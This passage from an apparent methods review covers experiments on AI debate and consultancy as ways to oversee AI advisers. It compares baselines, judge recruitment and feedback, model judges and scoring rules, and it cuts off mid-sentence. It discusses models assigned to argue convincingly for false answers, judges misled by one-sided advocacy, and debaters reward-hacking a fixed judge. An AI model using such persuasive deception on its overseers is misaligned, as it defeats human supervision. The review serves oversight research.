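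For Kenton and colleagues, that makes consultancy a weak baseline. They write that strong evidence for debate would be a clear win over direct answering, and ideally a score as good as the judge's with the article, and that they found neither. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues go further. In their view, the finding that debate beats assigned consultancy amounts to saying that it is better to hear both sides every time than to hear only the wrong side half of the time. They accept that this is worth confirming, but a researcher can't use it to find the best of several methods. (They propose replacing judge accuracy with the agent score difference, which compares how well an adviser does when arguing for the true answer and for the false one.)

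Roger (2024) argued in *Open consultancy* for a different baseline, in which the consultant chooses its own side. In a reply underneath, one of the researchers behind the consultancy experiments defended the 50/50 assignment as a way of measuring supervision. If a model is right 90% of the time, a judge who always agrees with it scores 90% without supervising anything, which leaves little room to see whether one method of supervision gives the judge more information than another. Starting from 50% makes such differences easier to detect. The researcher also expected that, in practice, people would concentrate their checking on cases where the model tends to be wrong, and where the odds are therefore closer to 50/50. The researcher added that nobody was proposing to use assigned consultancy to answer real questions.

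Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, when allowed to choose which answer to defend, argued for the right one on more than 90% of a sample of school mathematics problems. They conclude that blind trust would beat most oversight methods if judge accuracy were the only measure, and that open consultancy results depend heavily on how honest current models happen to be.

Roger seems right that the choice of baseline depends on the research question. Assigned consultancy is a useful baseline for working out how to make debate work, since it shows what the opponent contributes. But to show that debate is the best way to use an untrusted expert, an experiment has to compare it with the strongest simple alternative. The consultancy results from Khan and colleagues (78%) and Michael and colleagues (74%) serve only the first purpose. A report should state which question its experiment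 addresses.

### Three versions of open consultancy

In Roger's proposal, the consultant picks an answer and defends it, and training rewards it according to how convinced the judge is. After training, the user takes the consultant's choice, rather than the judge's verdict, as the final answer. If true answers are easier to argue for convincingly than false ones, the consultant should learn to choose true answers, even if it would otherwise tend to deceive.

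Kenton and colleagues used the same name for a different procedure. They took their assigned consultancies and kept those in which the assigned answer matched the one the consultant model gave when asked directly. This involved no training and no new sessions. The judge still made the final decision and could overrule the consultant. When Roger asked about the difference, they explained that they wanted to know what feedback a consultant would get in training, so the judge's verdict was the right thing to measure. Roger's comments also led them to look for bugs and correct some of their open-consultancy results.

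In the version used by Elasky and colleagues, the model argues for its own solution, and the judge marks that solution right or wrong. They chose this as their main baseline because it removes the critic without also making the model defend something it doesn't believe.

The disagreement over open consultancy is partly about whether truth has any advantage when only one side speaks. Khan, the first author of the 2024 debate study, replied to Roger that it may have none. A capable model can write a plausible argument that the square root of 3 is rational and another that it is irrational, and a judge who sees only one may accept either. In a debate the judge compares the two, so an argument that is convincing in consultancy can be unconvincing there. Roger agreed that debate would probably work better for very capable models, but thought only experiments could show when the difference starts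 to matter. Neither Kenton and colleagues nor Elasky and colleagues trained a consultant to choose the more convincing side, so their results don't settle the disagreement.

### How free choice could change a result

Judge accuracy in assigned consultancy is the average of accuracy when the consultant defends the right answer and when the consultant defends the wrong one. Michael and colleagues' judges scored 74% with human consultants. Dishonest consultants deceived them 40% of the time, so the judges were right in 60% of those sessions. Their accuracy with honest consultants must have been about 88%, because 88 and 60 average to 74.

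Now suppose that the consultant chooses its own answer and is right on a share *q* of the questions. If nothing else changes,

judge accuracy = 88%·q + 60%·(1 − q)

Kenton and colleagues report that their consultant model chose the right answer 88% of the time on tasks with a hidden article, 84% on text tasks with nothing hidden, and 71% on questions with images. The table applies those rates to Michael's judges.

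| Consultant is right | Judge's accuracy | Accuracy of a judge who always agrees |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (assigned) | 74% | 50% |
| 71% | 80% | 71% |
| 84% | 84% | 84% |
| 88% | 85% | 88% |

Michael's judges scored 84% with debate, ten points more than with assigned consultancy. With a consultant who is right 88% of the time, that advantage disappears, although the judges are no better at catching a lie. In the last row, they would score higher if they always agreed with the consultant, which is the problem that defenders of the 50/50 assignment had in mind.

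The calculation overstates accuracy under open consultancy, because a consultant who chooses freely will mostly be wrong on the harder questions, where the judge is also more likely to go wrong. Kenton and colleagues found that judges did about equally well with right answers whether or not the consultant had chosen them, but did worse with wrong answers when the consultant had chosen them. Even so, wrong answers make up only 12% of the sessions in the last row. If accuracy on them fell from 60% to 40%, total accuracy would fall from 85% to 82%, still far above 74%.

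A bigger uncertainty is how the judges would behave. Michael's judges knew that the consultant was as likely to be wrong as right and questioned what they heard. If they had known that the consultant was usually right, they would probably have trusted it more and caught fewer of the wrong answers. The example also combines human consultants with the error rate of a 2024 model, so we can't infer from it what an actual open consultancy would have scored.

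The same arithmetic gives the opposite result for Michael's GPT-4 consultants. They lied so poorly that judges did better when the consultants defended the wrong answer (87%) than when they defended the right one (74%). These figures average about 80%, but the average would have fallen to about 76% if GPT-4 had chosen its own side and been right 88% of the time. Readers can work this out only because the paper gives both figures, and any report that uses assigned consultancy should do the same.

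The overall average can also hide a difference that matters for training. On tasks with a hidden article, Kenton and colleagues found that judges were more accurate overall with open consultancy than with open debate, in which one debater defends the model's own answer and the other opposes it. Judges in open debate were somewhat less accurate when the model had chosen the right answer, but they were much more likely to catch the mistake when it had chosen the wrong one. A developer who worries about rewarding false answers might prefer open debate despite its lower overall accuracy.

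### Hearing both sides and hearing them argue

Debate differs from consultancy in at least two ways. In debate, the judge hears both sides, and the sides can answer each other. Arnesen and colleagues designed two further baselines to separate the effects of these differences. They trained one set of small Llama 3 models to win debates about stories hidden from the judge, and another to convince the judge as lone consultants. The judge was GPT-4-Turbo, which they had trained on earlier human judgments because the original model agreed with consultants 72% of the time. A well-calibrated judge would have agreed about half the time.

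| Condition | Judge accuracy | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | 68% | |
| Ensembled consultancy | 72% | The judge assesses a consultant for each answer separately, and the researchers average the two results |
| Double consultancy | 75% | The judge reads both consultants' arguments together |
| Debate | 77% | Each side can read and answer the other's opening speech |

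Seven points of the nine-point gap between single consultancy and debate were present even when neither side could respond to the other. This supports the complaint by Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues that comparing debate with assigned consultancy mainly shows the value of hearing both sides. The other two points may not come entirely from rebuttals, because the debaters had trained in debates while all the consultants had trained alone. Accuracy was also the same whether each debater gave one speech, with no chance to reply, or two.

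The judge's accuracy rose by 4 points as the debaters got better at winning, but there was no such rise in any form of consultancy, including double consultancy. During training, the debaters came to quote the story almost twice as much, while the consultants repeated themselves. Debate and double consultancy may therefore produce similar accuracy today but still train models to behave differently. However, these were 8-billion-parameter models, and stronger ones might make better use of the chance to reply in a debate.

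The name "double consultancy" has a second meaning. Elasky and colleagues use it for a preliminary test in which they added another independent consultant, who was not assigned the opposite side, so that consultancy would generate as many answers as debate.

Openings-only conditions remove the speeches after the initial positions. In openings-only consultancy, the judge sees the problem and the proposed solution with no argument for it. Adding the proposer's speeches turns this into full consultancy, so the difference in results between the two is the effect of one-sided advocacy. Adding only the critic's initial position to openings-only consultancy shows the effect of a second opinion.

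It also matters whether the judge can ask questions, and "consultancy" is used both when the judge can and when the judge can't. Michael's judges questioned the consultant themselves. In what Khan and colleagues call static consultancy, GPT-4-Turbo asked the questions and the human judge read the transcript afterwards. Arnesen and colleagues allowed no questions, so their single consultancy is close to what Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues call Propaganda, where the judge reads one argument for one answer.

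In that team's small experiment, with 100 mathematics problems and GPT-4o mini as the judge, letting the judge ask questions seemed to do harm. By their measure, Propaganda did no better than the judge working alone, and consultancy with questions did worse than both. They suspect that the exchange gave the consultant more chances to mislead the judge. Some of the advisers also had a calculator, which the judge did not. Khan and colleagues had found the opposite with stories hidden from the judge. Their model judge became more accurate with more rounds of questions, perhaps because it grew less deferential. The tasks, models and measures all differ, so neither result can replace a test on the task at hand.

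### Baselines for training

An experiment that trains a model needs a comparison with another way of training it. The usual one is reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a model instead of a person scores the outputs. RLAIF can mean several things, and Elasky and colleagues describe a ladder of such baselines. On the lowest rung where the judge assesses an answer, it sees only the problem and the solution. On the next, it also reads the model's defence of its solution. A team that compares debate only with the lower of these two rungs can't tell whether the critic helped or whether any discussion would have helped as much.

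Training on verified answers replaces the judge with the answer key. It serves as an upper reference, since no key would be available in real use, and it helps readers interpret gains that look small by themselves. In the 2026 training study by Kenton and colleagues, adding a critic raised the solver's peak accuracy by 2.1 points, while training on the correct answers raised it by only 4.7.

Finding the point in training where a solver's accuracy peaks requires an answer key. A developer who saw only the reward would have trained the baseline, a solver without a critic, past that point. Comparing peak accuracies therefore favors the baseline. A report should also give the accuracy at the end of training and explain how the researchers chose when to compare the solvers with and without a critic.

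### Matching words, evidence and compute

Michael and colleagues doubled their consultants' limits, which equalised how much people could write per round but not how much they wrote. The last two rows of the table are approximate because each is the average number of rounds multiplied by the average per round.

| | Human debate | Human consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds | 2.7 | 4.0 |
| Characters per round | 1,319 | 1,004 |
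| New quotation per round, in characters | 362 | 402 |
| Characters per session | about 3,560 | about 4,020 |
| New quotation per session, in characters | about 980 | about 1,610 |

Michael's paper describes the debates as 68% of the length of the consultancies, which matches the ratio of rounds. In characters, the debates were about 89% as long, because debaters wrote more in each round. The difference in evidence was much larger. Judges in consultancies saw over 60% more of the story and were still less accurate, so extra text or evidence can't explain why debate did better in this experiment. A comparison of length needs to state its unit, and conditions with equal limits may still differ in how much they use.

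Debate also beat consultancy in Khan and colleagues' early trials with people, before they controlled for length. From the sixth trial on, they gave consultants twice the word limit of debaters to rule out the explanation that debates won because they were longer. Kenton and colleagues did not make this adjustment.

Compute is harder to match because much of it goes into drafts the judge never sees. In the main test by Khan and colleagues, consultants chose among 16 drafts just as debaters did, so a debate and a consultancy could each use up to 14,400 words of drafts. Kenton and colleagues say that debaters chose among four drafts but mention no such step for consultants. If the consultants wrote only one draft, a debate used up to 3,600 words of drafts and a consultancy up to 450. Any such difference probably had little effect on the result, since cutting the debaters to one draft didn't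 substantially lower the judge's accuracy, but the paper should have stated the number of drafts for both roles.

Direct answering usually uses the least compute, because the judge answers only once. With the compute of a full debate, the judge could answer many times and take the majority answer. Kenton and colleagues cite a 2023 finding by Huang and colleagues that models debating to improve their own reasoning do no better than a majority vote over the same number of responses. The number of votes also needs to match between debate and consultancy. When Khan and colleagues took the majority of several verdicts from GPT-4-Turbo, its accuracy rose by 4 points after debates and fell by up to half a point after consultancies. Using several votes in one condition and a single vote in the other would therefore confound the effect of voting with the effect of the protocol.

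## Reporting who the judges are and how they were trained

People who judged debates for Michael and colleagues were right 84% of the time, and people who judged for Khan and colleagues were right 88% of the time. Both groups answered questions about stories they couldn't read, so it is tempting to treat the two figures as measurements of the same thing. But the teams chose and prepared their judges for different purposes. (The numbers of sessions per judge are averages.)

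| | Michael and colleagues | Khan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | 19 people, who also served as debaters | 21 people, kept from 30 recruits |
| Source | University debate team (12), research team (6), one master's student | Referrals through Pareto, a platform for paid annotators |
| Sessions judged | About 22 each in the whole study | About 45 each in the final test, after well over 100 each in training and pilot rounds |
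| Correct answer shown | After every session | Only in the first week, on easier questions |
| Other preparation | Group reviews of sessions that went wrong | A game that trains people to give realistic probabilities |
| Pay | Hourly, plus a leaderboard | $35 an hour |

Michael's team wanted to know how well debate works once everyone has learned to play it, because the theoretical case for debate concerns players who can no longer improve. The team could collect only a few hundred sessions, so they used feedback to speed up learning. They acknowledge that a real debate system may not have such feedback, since nobody may know the right answers.

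Khan's team wanted to know how well people do on hard questions when correct answers exist only for easy ones. They trained their judges on easy questions about articles from the magazine *Slate*, then tested them on hard questions about science fiction without telling them how they did.

The 84% therefore comes from coached judges, and the 88% from screened judges who worked without feedback. Averaging the two would give 86%, which describes neither group. The four-point difference doesn't show that screening works better than coaching, because the debaters also differed. They were people in the first study and GPT-4-Turbo in the second.

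### Recruitment and expertise

"Human judges" can mean experienced debaters or people hired online for half an hour. In Michael's study, the 12 undergraduates had all debated competitively for at least a year, and the master's student had studied Jewish legal reasoning for six years. Everyone in the judging pool also took turns defending false answers, which probably helped them recognise misleading arguments when they judged.

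In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) used two other kinds of judge. For their first study they recruited 192 people through Prolific, a website for research participants, who spent about seven minutes on each of four questions. For the second they hired 106 freelancers through Upwork, who had all done well on a short version of the task. These freelancers answered 48 questions over several weeks, with about 20 minutes of online research for each. The rules allowed substitutes, and at least one freelancer handed the work to somebody else. Substitutions are worth reporting because the person who passed the short version may not be the person who judged.

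Reports have to describe judges' expertise in relation to the task. Recchia and colleagues chose law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language, because few participants would know the answers. They also reanalysed data from Bowman and colleagues, whose participants had outperformed a model when they could consult it. On general-knowledge questions, participants did worse when they had exchanged more than one message with the model. This suggested a simple strategy of answering the questions one knows and accepting the model's answer to the rest.

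An invented example shows how well that can work. Suppose a model is right on 75% of two-answer questions, and a person knows 20% of the answers and guesses the rest. Alone, the person scores 60%. If the person answers the familiar questions and copies the model on the others, the score is

20% + (80% × 75%) = 80%

A judge working with a model can beat the model alone by five points without checking any of its claims, because the judge already knows some answers the model gets wrong. This figure assumes that the model is equally accurate on questions the judge can and can't answer alone. The advantage will shrink as models learn what only people used to know. So readers need the judges' unaided accuracy, and preferably their experience in the subject, to interpret a gain.

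### Instructions, practice and feedback

Instructions determine what the judge is trying to do. Michael and colleagues asked their judges to work out which answer the question writer marked as correct. A judge could therefore consider what the writer probably had in mind, and even what mistakes the writer might have made. A judge told to find the true answer would sometimes choose differently.

Judges can also misunderstand a sound instruction. During training, Khan and colleagues showed their judges a score based on a rule that rewards honest probabilities. Many judges concluded that they would score well by always being as confident as possible. The team removed the score, told the judges to aim for realistic confidence, and had them play the calibration game for an hour or two. A report that gave only the scoring rule would have misled readers about what the judges were doing.

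Judges who get no feedback after training can still get practice. Khan's judges gave 2,362 verdicts in pilot rounds before the final test, or about 110 each. They had judged many more sessions than Michael's judges ever did, but with far less information about their mistakes. Reports should state how many sessions judges completed and how much feedback they received.

Reports should describe judges' training and experience separately for each condition. Khan's team divided the training questions equally among the forms of debate and consultancy. Michael's team began collecting debates in February 2023, but developed the consultancy condition only in June and added AI debaters in July. When regular group reviews started, participants were experienced with human debates but still learning to judge consultancies.

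It's hard to say which condition this favoured. The consultancy judges were less familiar with the format, but the debate results include everyone's first attempts. Debate's advantage remained just significant (p = 0.049) after adjusting for which judges took part in which condition. That adjustment accounts for differences between judges, but not for how much practice each judge had in each format.

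Feedback in a small group may also teach people about each other. The software hid the debaters' names during each session and revealed them afterwards. After a few months, a judge might recognise a colleague's style and remember how that colleague behaves when lying. Michael's feedback form asked participants to guess who else had been in the session, so the team could measure such recognition. The share of correct guesses would be useful to report in any study that reuses a small pool of people.

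### Pay, exclusions and knowledge of the hypothesis

With flat hourly pay, a judge loses no money by being careless. The leaderboard gave Michael's judges another reason to try, and the score was meant to make an extra round worthwhile whenever it would help. Even so, a quarter of the wrong verdicts in human debates came after a single round, before either side could answer the other. Michael and colleagues suspect that they had not accounted for the effort of judging another round.

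In their second study, Recchia and colleagues showed all the freelancers an answer from GPT-4 and gave half a list of questions, also written by GPT-4, to guide their research. They changed the pay halfway through the study. The first wave of freelancers received $17.50 per question, plus $100 for writing down their reasoning. The second wave received $15 more for each right answer to 45 of the 48 questions.

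| | With research guide | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| First wave (67 people) | 72% | 74% |
| Second wave (39 people) | 75% | 74% |

Only the first-wave difference was statistically significant. The bonus may have made people more careful with the guide, but the instructions also changed between the waves and the second wave was much smaller, so the cause is unclear. Readers can at least see the problem because the paper describes both pay schemes and gives results for each wave. They could not have seen it from the combined figures alone, 73% and 74%.

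What the bonus is for also matters. In Recchia's first study, some participants knew they could earn £6 if a model that imitated their style of questioning became at least ten percentage points more accurate. Nobody earned the bonus, and knowing about it had no significant effect on accuracy. We can infer very little from this about what would happen if people were paid for right answers.

Excluding judges changes whose accuracy the study measures. Khan and colleagues had all 30 recruits judge 24 hard questions, then removed those in the bottom quarter for agreement with the others, along with anyone whose written explanations they rated as poor. They didn't use the answer key to choose judges, because a supervisor of very advanced systems would not have one and because selecting for accuracy on hard questions would have used the labels indirectly.

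If the 21 remaining judges score 88% and the nine who left would have scored 78% (an invented figure), all 30 together would score 85%. Both figures are correct, but a team that hires 30 similar people and keeps them all should expect 85%. The advantage over consultancy might also change if weaker judges have particular trouble with a lone adviser.

If most judges share a mistake, selecting by agreement penalises those who don't make it. Khan and colleagues checked afterwards and found that agreement and accuracy ranked the workers very similarly, so this method seems to have worked on their questions. It might not work on questions with a popular wrong answer.

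Recchia and colleagues published their exclusion rules before the first study began. They replaced anyone who averaged under two minutes per question or failed more than three comprehension questions. Publishing the rules in advance protects against choosing them after seeing the results, which a detailed description alone cannot do.

The last item to report is what the judges knew about the hypothesis. Michael's paper had seven authors, and six of them were also judges and debaters. They knew what the study was testing, and a judge can always see whether a session has one adviser or two, so an author might concentrate harder in debates without meaning to. The answer key limits this bias, since nobody can just declare a verdict correct. Separate accuracy figures for the six authors and the 13 others would show whether knowing the hypothesis mattered, although the others had attended review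 sessions with the authors and may have guessed it.

Paid judges who don't know the researchers can also guess the hypothesis. In a survey during Khan's pilot rounds, 75% of the judges who replied said they found debates easier to judge than consultancies. Judges who see both conditions for weeks will form views about them, and giving each judge a single session is one way to avoid this.

### What the judges believed beforehand

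Michael's judges started with almost no opinion, which makes the debate's effect easy to see. But real supervisors will often have a view about the question or the model.

Recchia and colleagues studied the second kind of belief. They told participants that the model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". It was right on three questions out of four. In the first study, people were right 55% of the time alone and 71% after talking to the model. They would have scored 75% by always agreeing with its original answer. Some participants also read arguments for both answers before the conversation. This didn't significantly improve accuracy overall, but it did on the questions the model had got wrong. That result comes from an exploratory analysis, so it needs a new test.

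More worryingly, people in the second study became more confident in the model's answer after doing their own online research, even when the answer was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports what one already thinks. An answer with a false conclusion usually contains many true statements, and each one a judge verifies can make the conclusion seem more credible.

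The study also included ten people who did the same research without seeing any AI answer. They averaged 73%, about the same as the people who had seen one. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people in the main experiment, and two scored 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few to establish that the model's advice was useless, but their scores show how much individual judges differ. Michael's two best judges together judged 36 human debates and were right in all of them. An average over a handful of judges can depend heavily on who was available, so papers should report the spread of individual scores alongside it.

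Rahman and colleagues (2025) studied judges' beliefs about the question itself, dividing human and model judges into those with mainstream views and those with sceptical ones. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, divided judges similarly but gave each person only one session, so that one debate could not influence the next. They recruited 507 people through Prolific and chose unfamiliar scientific and technical topics. About half the participants began with a false general belief, such as that supersonic airliners never existed.

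Each participant chose between two specific statements, read an exchange written by Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate but did not change significantly with consultancy (51.3% to 48.8%).

The 507 people were split across five conditions, so these results come from far fewer. The percentages are consistent with 38 of 92 people answering correctly at first and 53 at the end for debate, and 41 of 80 at first and 39 at the end for consultancy. The debate group also started ten points lower. Some of its rise could be regression to the mean, since a group that guesses unluckily the first time tends to do better the next. The final scores differ by about nine points, which can easily happen by chance in groups of this size. The result is encouraging for debate, but too weak to establish that debate works and consultancy doesn't.

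Another group read a debate and then answered a different question on the same general topic. Their score rose from 50.6% before the debate to 58.4% after it, which was not a significant improvement. The uncertainty is too large to tell whether the effect transfers, though Carro and colleagues think it does because this score is close to the other debate group's.

The mix of beliefs among the judges can determine which protocol looks better. Carro and colleagues instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold either the true or the false general belief and had it judge debates and consultancies. After debates, accuracy rose from 91% to 93% with the true belief and fell from 13% to 8% with the false one. After consultancies, accuracy fell from 92% to 75% with the true belief and rose from 11% to 21% with the false one. The middle row of the table gives their overall results, and the other two rows apply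 the same rates to different mixes of beliefs.

| Judges who start with the true belief | Before and after debate | Before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 21% → 17% | 19% → 26% |
| 50% | 52% → 51% | 52% → 48% |
| 90% | 84% → 85% | 84% → 70% |

Debate comes out 15 points ahead if most judges start out right and about ten points behind if most start out wrong, even though the protocols are the same in both rows. A team that expects its judges to have opinions should therefore ask for those opinions before the session and report accuracy separately for judges who started out right and those who started out wrong.

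### Describing a model judge

A report should give a model judge's exact version and the date it was used. Khan and colleagues list identifiers including "gpt-4-1106-preview", which names a particular release, and "gpt-3.5-turbo", which doesn't. OpenAI could point the second name at a new model without changing the name, so their appendix also gives the dates of the runs, the best available substitute for an exact version. For the comparison on the questions used with people, they ran debate on 10 January 2024 and consultancy on 26 January. With an undated judge, an update between those dates could have been mistaken for a difference between protocols.

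A report should state the judge model's reasoning setting along with its version, since Kenton and colleagues (2026) got two very different judges from one model by switching its hidden reasoning on or off.

The prompt can matter as much. Khan's first judge prompt explained that software had verified some quotations and not others. To test whether the judge used these labels, the team took finished debates on 150 questions and changed the labels so that one side's genuine quotations appeared as unverified. The judge's accuracy stayed about the same whichever side's labels they changed, so it was ignoring them. With a stricter prompt, accuracy was high when the dishonest debater's quotations looked unverified and low when the honest debater's did, as should happen when a judge uses the labels.

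Papers should report measurements of a judge model's bias alongside its version and prompt. For position bias, they should report how often the verdict changes when the answers swap places. The judge's confidence doesn't reliably reveal this bias. GPT-4-Turbo sometimes reversed its verdict after a swap even when it had been more than 98% sure. A verbal summary isn't enough either, as Khan and colleagues call the position bias of their human judges "minimal" in one place and similar to GPT-4-Turbo's in another. For length bias, a team can compare verdicts on short and long versions of the same argument, or at least report how often the longer side wins.

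### Frozen, prompted and fine-tuned judges

Researchers can use a model as a judge without changes, put worked examples in its prompt, or fine-tune it for judging. Khan and colleagues tried all three. With two to four example debates in the prompt, GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy rose by about six points, while GPT-3.5-Turbo's fell. Many of the differences between protocols in this field are no larger than that, so a comparison is unfair if the judge gets examples in only one condition.

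They also fine-tuned GPT-3.5-Turbo on 569 examples from Michael's human debates. It became a better judge when trained to give only the correct letter but a worse one when trained to imitate the human judges' written reasoning as well, though "fine-tuned on human debates" would describe both versions.

Michael and colleagues warn that a judge trained on correct answers may learn to answer from memory and ignore the debate, particularly if it has already seen the stories, which are in the public domain and probably in GPT-4's training data. They suggest that training on people's verdicts instead might help. A simple check is to test the judge with and without the debate, before and after training. If the score without the debate rises as much as the score with it, the judge hasn't become any better at judging.

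Arnesen and colleagues trained their judge on human verdicts. This makes it a better substitute for a careful person, so their results are better evidence of what debate could achieve with good judging. Kenton and colleagues (2026) used a judge with no special training and kept it fixed. Their experiment shows what happens when models spend a long time learning to please a supervisor that can't adapt. Because the judge stays the same, any drop in its reliability must come from changes in the models.

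A report should say when the judge's training stopped, because a team can train a judge and then freeze it. According to Khan and colleagues, the work in Radhakrishnan's 2023 progress update on debate research at Anthropic used reinforcement learning to train debaters for single-turn debates, with no human judges. The description "a model judged debates between trained debaters" fits this work, Arnesen's and Kenton's equally well, but it gives almost no information about the judge.

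Michael and colleagues recommend that people instead keep correcting the judge as the debaters improve. This might prevent much of the reward hacking that a fixed judge allows. But the judge's accuracy would reflect changes in both the judge and the debaters, so the experimenters would need to keep an old copy of the judge and have it assess the same debates.

### Whether the judge checks anything

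A judge can reach the right verdict by testing a critic's claim or by trusting the critic. In the experiment by Elasky and colleagues, some of the model judges tested the critic's objection, while others only summarised it. Accuracy alone can't distinguish the two methods while the critic is right, because trusting the critic also gives the right verdict. The difference appears when a critic learns to raise false objections.

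Recchia and colleagues examined whether human judges checked the model's answers. They read the 72 conversations that look like successes for oversight because the model's original answer was wrong but the participant still ended up with the right one.

| What happened | Conversations |
|---|---|
| The participant drew out contradictions or combined information from several questions | 40 |
| The model changed its mind and supported the right answer | 20 |
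| The participant learned nothing useful | 6 |
| The participant apparently chose the right answer by mistake | 4 |
| The participant already knew the answer | 1 |
| The participant broke the rules and consulted another source | 1 |

The judge's own questioning clearly contributed in only 40 of the 72. Recchia and colleagues add that many of these judges succeeded by catching the model in a contradiction, which wouldn't work against a model that lies consistently.

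Wrong verdicts are informative in the same way. Michael and colleagues found that the judge had missed a clear argument from the honest side in 38% of the human debates that ended in a wrong verdict. The corresponding figure in Khan and colleagues' study was 25%, and in another 4% the judge's explanation showed that they had meant to choose the other answer. Better instructions or a better interface can reduce such errors without changing the protocol.

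Researchers can read a model judge's reasoning and count how often it works through a claim for itself. Written reasoning may not reflect how the model decided, so it is better to change the input as well. Khan's test with the quotation labels is a good example, although it shows only that the judge noticed the labels. To find out whether a judge checks arguments, a team could insert a false objection into debates about correct solutions and report how often the judge accepts it.

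### When a model can stand in for human judges

If a model will do the supervising in practice, as in training on AI feedback, a model judge isn't a substitute for a human judge. Problems arise when researchers use a model judge to save time and money, then draw conclusions about human oversight.

The evidence for using model judges in place of people is mixed. In Khan's experiment, people and models agreed that debate beat consultancy, but not on how large the advantage was. People and models also differed in how they responded to particular debaters. Khan and colleagues had used model judges to rate each debater's persuasiveness, and GPT-4-Turbo got 141 points, Claude 2.1 got 79 and GPT-3.5-Turbo got −60. When people judged debates between two copies of the same model, their accuracy was nearly the same with Claude 2.1 as with GPT-3.5-Turbo, despite the gap of 139 points. It was clearly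 higher with GPT-4-Turbo, which was rated only 62 points above Claude 2.1. The questions differed, which may account for some of this. Khan and colleagues concluded that people and models find different things persuasive.

On the same transcripts, people were underconfident after debates, while GPT-4-Turbo was overconfident. A rule such as "accept any verdict with over 90% confidence" would therefore need a different threshold for each.

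Carro and colleagues provide the most recent comparison, with results for several model judges that had no instructions about what to believe.

| Judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% (significant) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% (significant) |

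The title of their paper contrasts people who correct themselves with models that don't, but part of the difference comes from their starting points. People began at 41% and had much to correct, while most of the models already knew most of the answers. When the researchers instructed models to hold the same true and false beliefs as the human participants, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro improved significantly and the other three large models did not. Even then, people and models are not closely matched, because a person with a false belief may be glad to learn better, while a model that keeps defending a belief from its instructions may just be following them.

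On this evidence, model judges can reasonably replace people for comparing many versions of a protocol before a human test. They can also support claims about which of two protocols is better, once the team has seen people and models agree on a sample. They are poor substitutes for estimating how often people will be right, how confident people will be, or how people with strong opinions will react. People and models don't need to judge many of the same questions. Khan and colleagues ran their model judges on 400 questions, and also on the 47 that people judged.

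## Scoring debate and consultancy

Nearly every debate study reports judge accuracy, but a team can calculate about ten other figures from the same sessions. Which protocol scores better sometimes depends on the figure used. The table lists the question each figure is used to answer.

| Measure | Question |
|---|---|
| Judge accuracy | How often is the final decision right? |
| Accuracy by side | Does the judge believe false arguments or doubt true ones? |
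| Win rate and Elo | How persuasive is this advocate? |
| Log and Brier scores | How good are the judge's probabilities? |
| Calibration error | When the judge is 80% sure, is it right 80% of the time? |
| Selective accuracy | How accurate is the judge if it may decline to decide? |
| Macro-F1 and Matthews correlation | Can the judge tell right answers from wrong ones when most are right? |
| Agent score difference | How much does an advocate gain by arguing for the truth? |

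### Accuracy and the side the advocate took

Judge accuracy, the share of decisions that match the answer key, suits debates between two answers, where guessing gives 50%. For assigned consultancy, Khan and colleagues average two figures:

judge accuracy = ½ × (accuracy with honest consultants + accuracy with dishonest consultants)

"Honest" here means only that the consultant's assigned answer was the right one. Suppose a judge is right 88% of the time with honest consultants and 60% of the time with dishonest ones, as in Michael's study. If seven of the judge's ten consultants are honest, about 80% of the judge's decisions should be right. If only three are honest, about 68% should be. The average of the two rates is 74% in both cases. Khan's human judges got their consultants at random, so the team averaged the two rates for each judge.

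Khan's results give another reason to report the two figures separately. When the team let consultants choose the most persuasive draft from a larger set, the dishonest consultants gained more than the honest ones, and judge accuracy fell. The average alone would have shown that accuracy fell, but not why.

### Win rate and Elo

An advocate's win rate is the share of sessions in which the judge picks that advocate's answer. A team can calculate it without an answer key, so they can use it to tune debaters on questions whose answers nobody knows. Some answers are easier to defend than others, so Khan and colleagues had each pair of debaters argue every question twice, with the sides swapped, and averaged the results.

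In consultancy, a higher win rate can go with lower judge accuracy. If half the sessions are dishonest, a consultant who won every time would leave the judge with 50% accuracy. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, human consultants had an average win rate of 64% across honest and dishonest sessions, compared with about 44% for GPT-4. But judges were right more often with GPT-4, which was worse at lying.

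Elo ratings turn the win rates from many pairings into one number per debater. For debaters with ratings E₁ and E₂,

expected win rate of debater 1 = 1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400))

An Elo lead of 100 points means a win rate of about 64%, a lead of 200 about 76%, and a lead of 400 about 91%. Only the differences between ratings are meaningful. Khan and colleagues set the zero at Claude 2.1 writing a single draft. When they had other models judge the same matches, the ratings changed. A debater rated 140 in one paper may therefore be weaker than one rated 80 in another.

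Khan and colleagues also gave each debater two ratings, one for defending right answers and one for defending wrong ones, which requires the answer key. When a model debates a copy of itself, the win rate of the copy defending the right answer equals the judge's accuracy, so a gap of 200 points corresponds to an accuracy of about 76%. The gap was larger for debaters with higher overall ratings, and this is a large part of the team's case that more persuasive debaters help the judge find the truth.

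### Scoring the judge's probabilities

The log score is the logarithm of the probability the judge assigned to the right answer, so it reflects how sure the judge was, which accuracy does not. The table gives the averages Michael and colleagues found, including their penalty of 0.05 for each extra round.

| | Judge accuracy | Average score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 84% | −0.89 | 0.11 |
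| Human consultancy | 74% | −1.24 | 0.17 |
| GPT-4 debate | 78% | −1.20 | 0.16 |
| GPT-4 consultancy | 80% | −1.16 | 0.17 |

A judge who put 50% on each answer and stopped immediately would have scored −1. In three of the four conditions, the judges scored lower than that, although they were right at least 74% of the time. The penalty for extra rounds explains some of the gap, but four rounds lower the score by only about 0.2. Without the penalty, human consultancy would still score about −1.04.

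Most of the loss probably comes from confident mistakes. Take a judge who is right 74% of the time and always 95% sure. The average log score is

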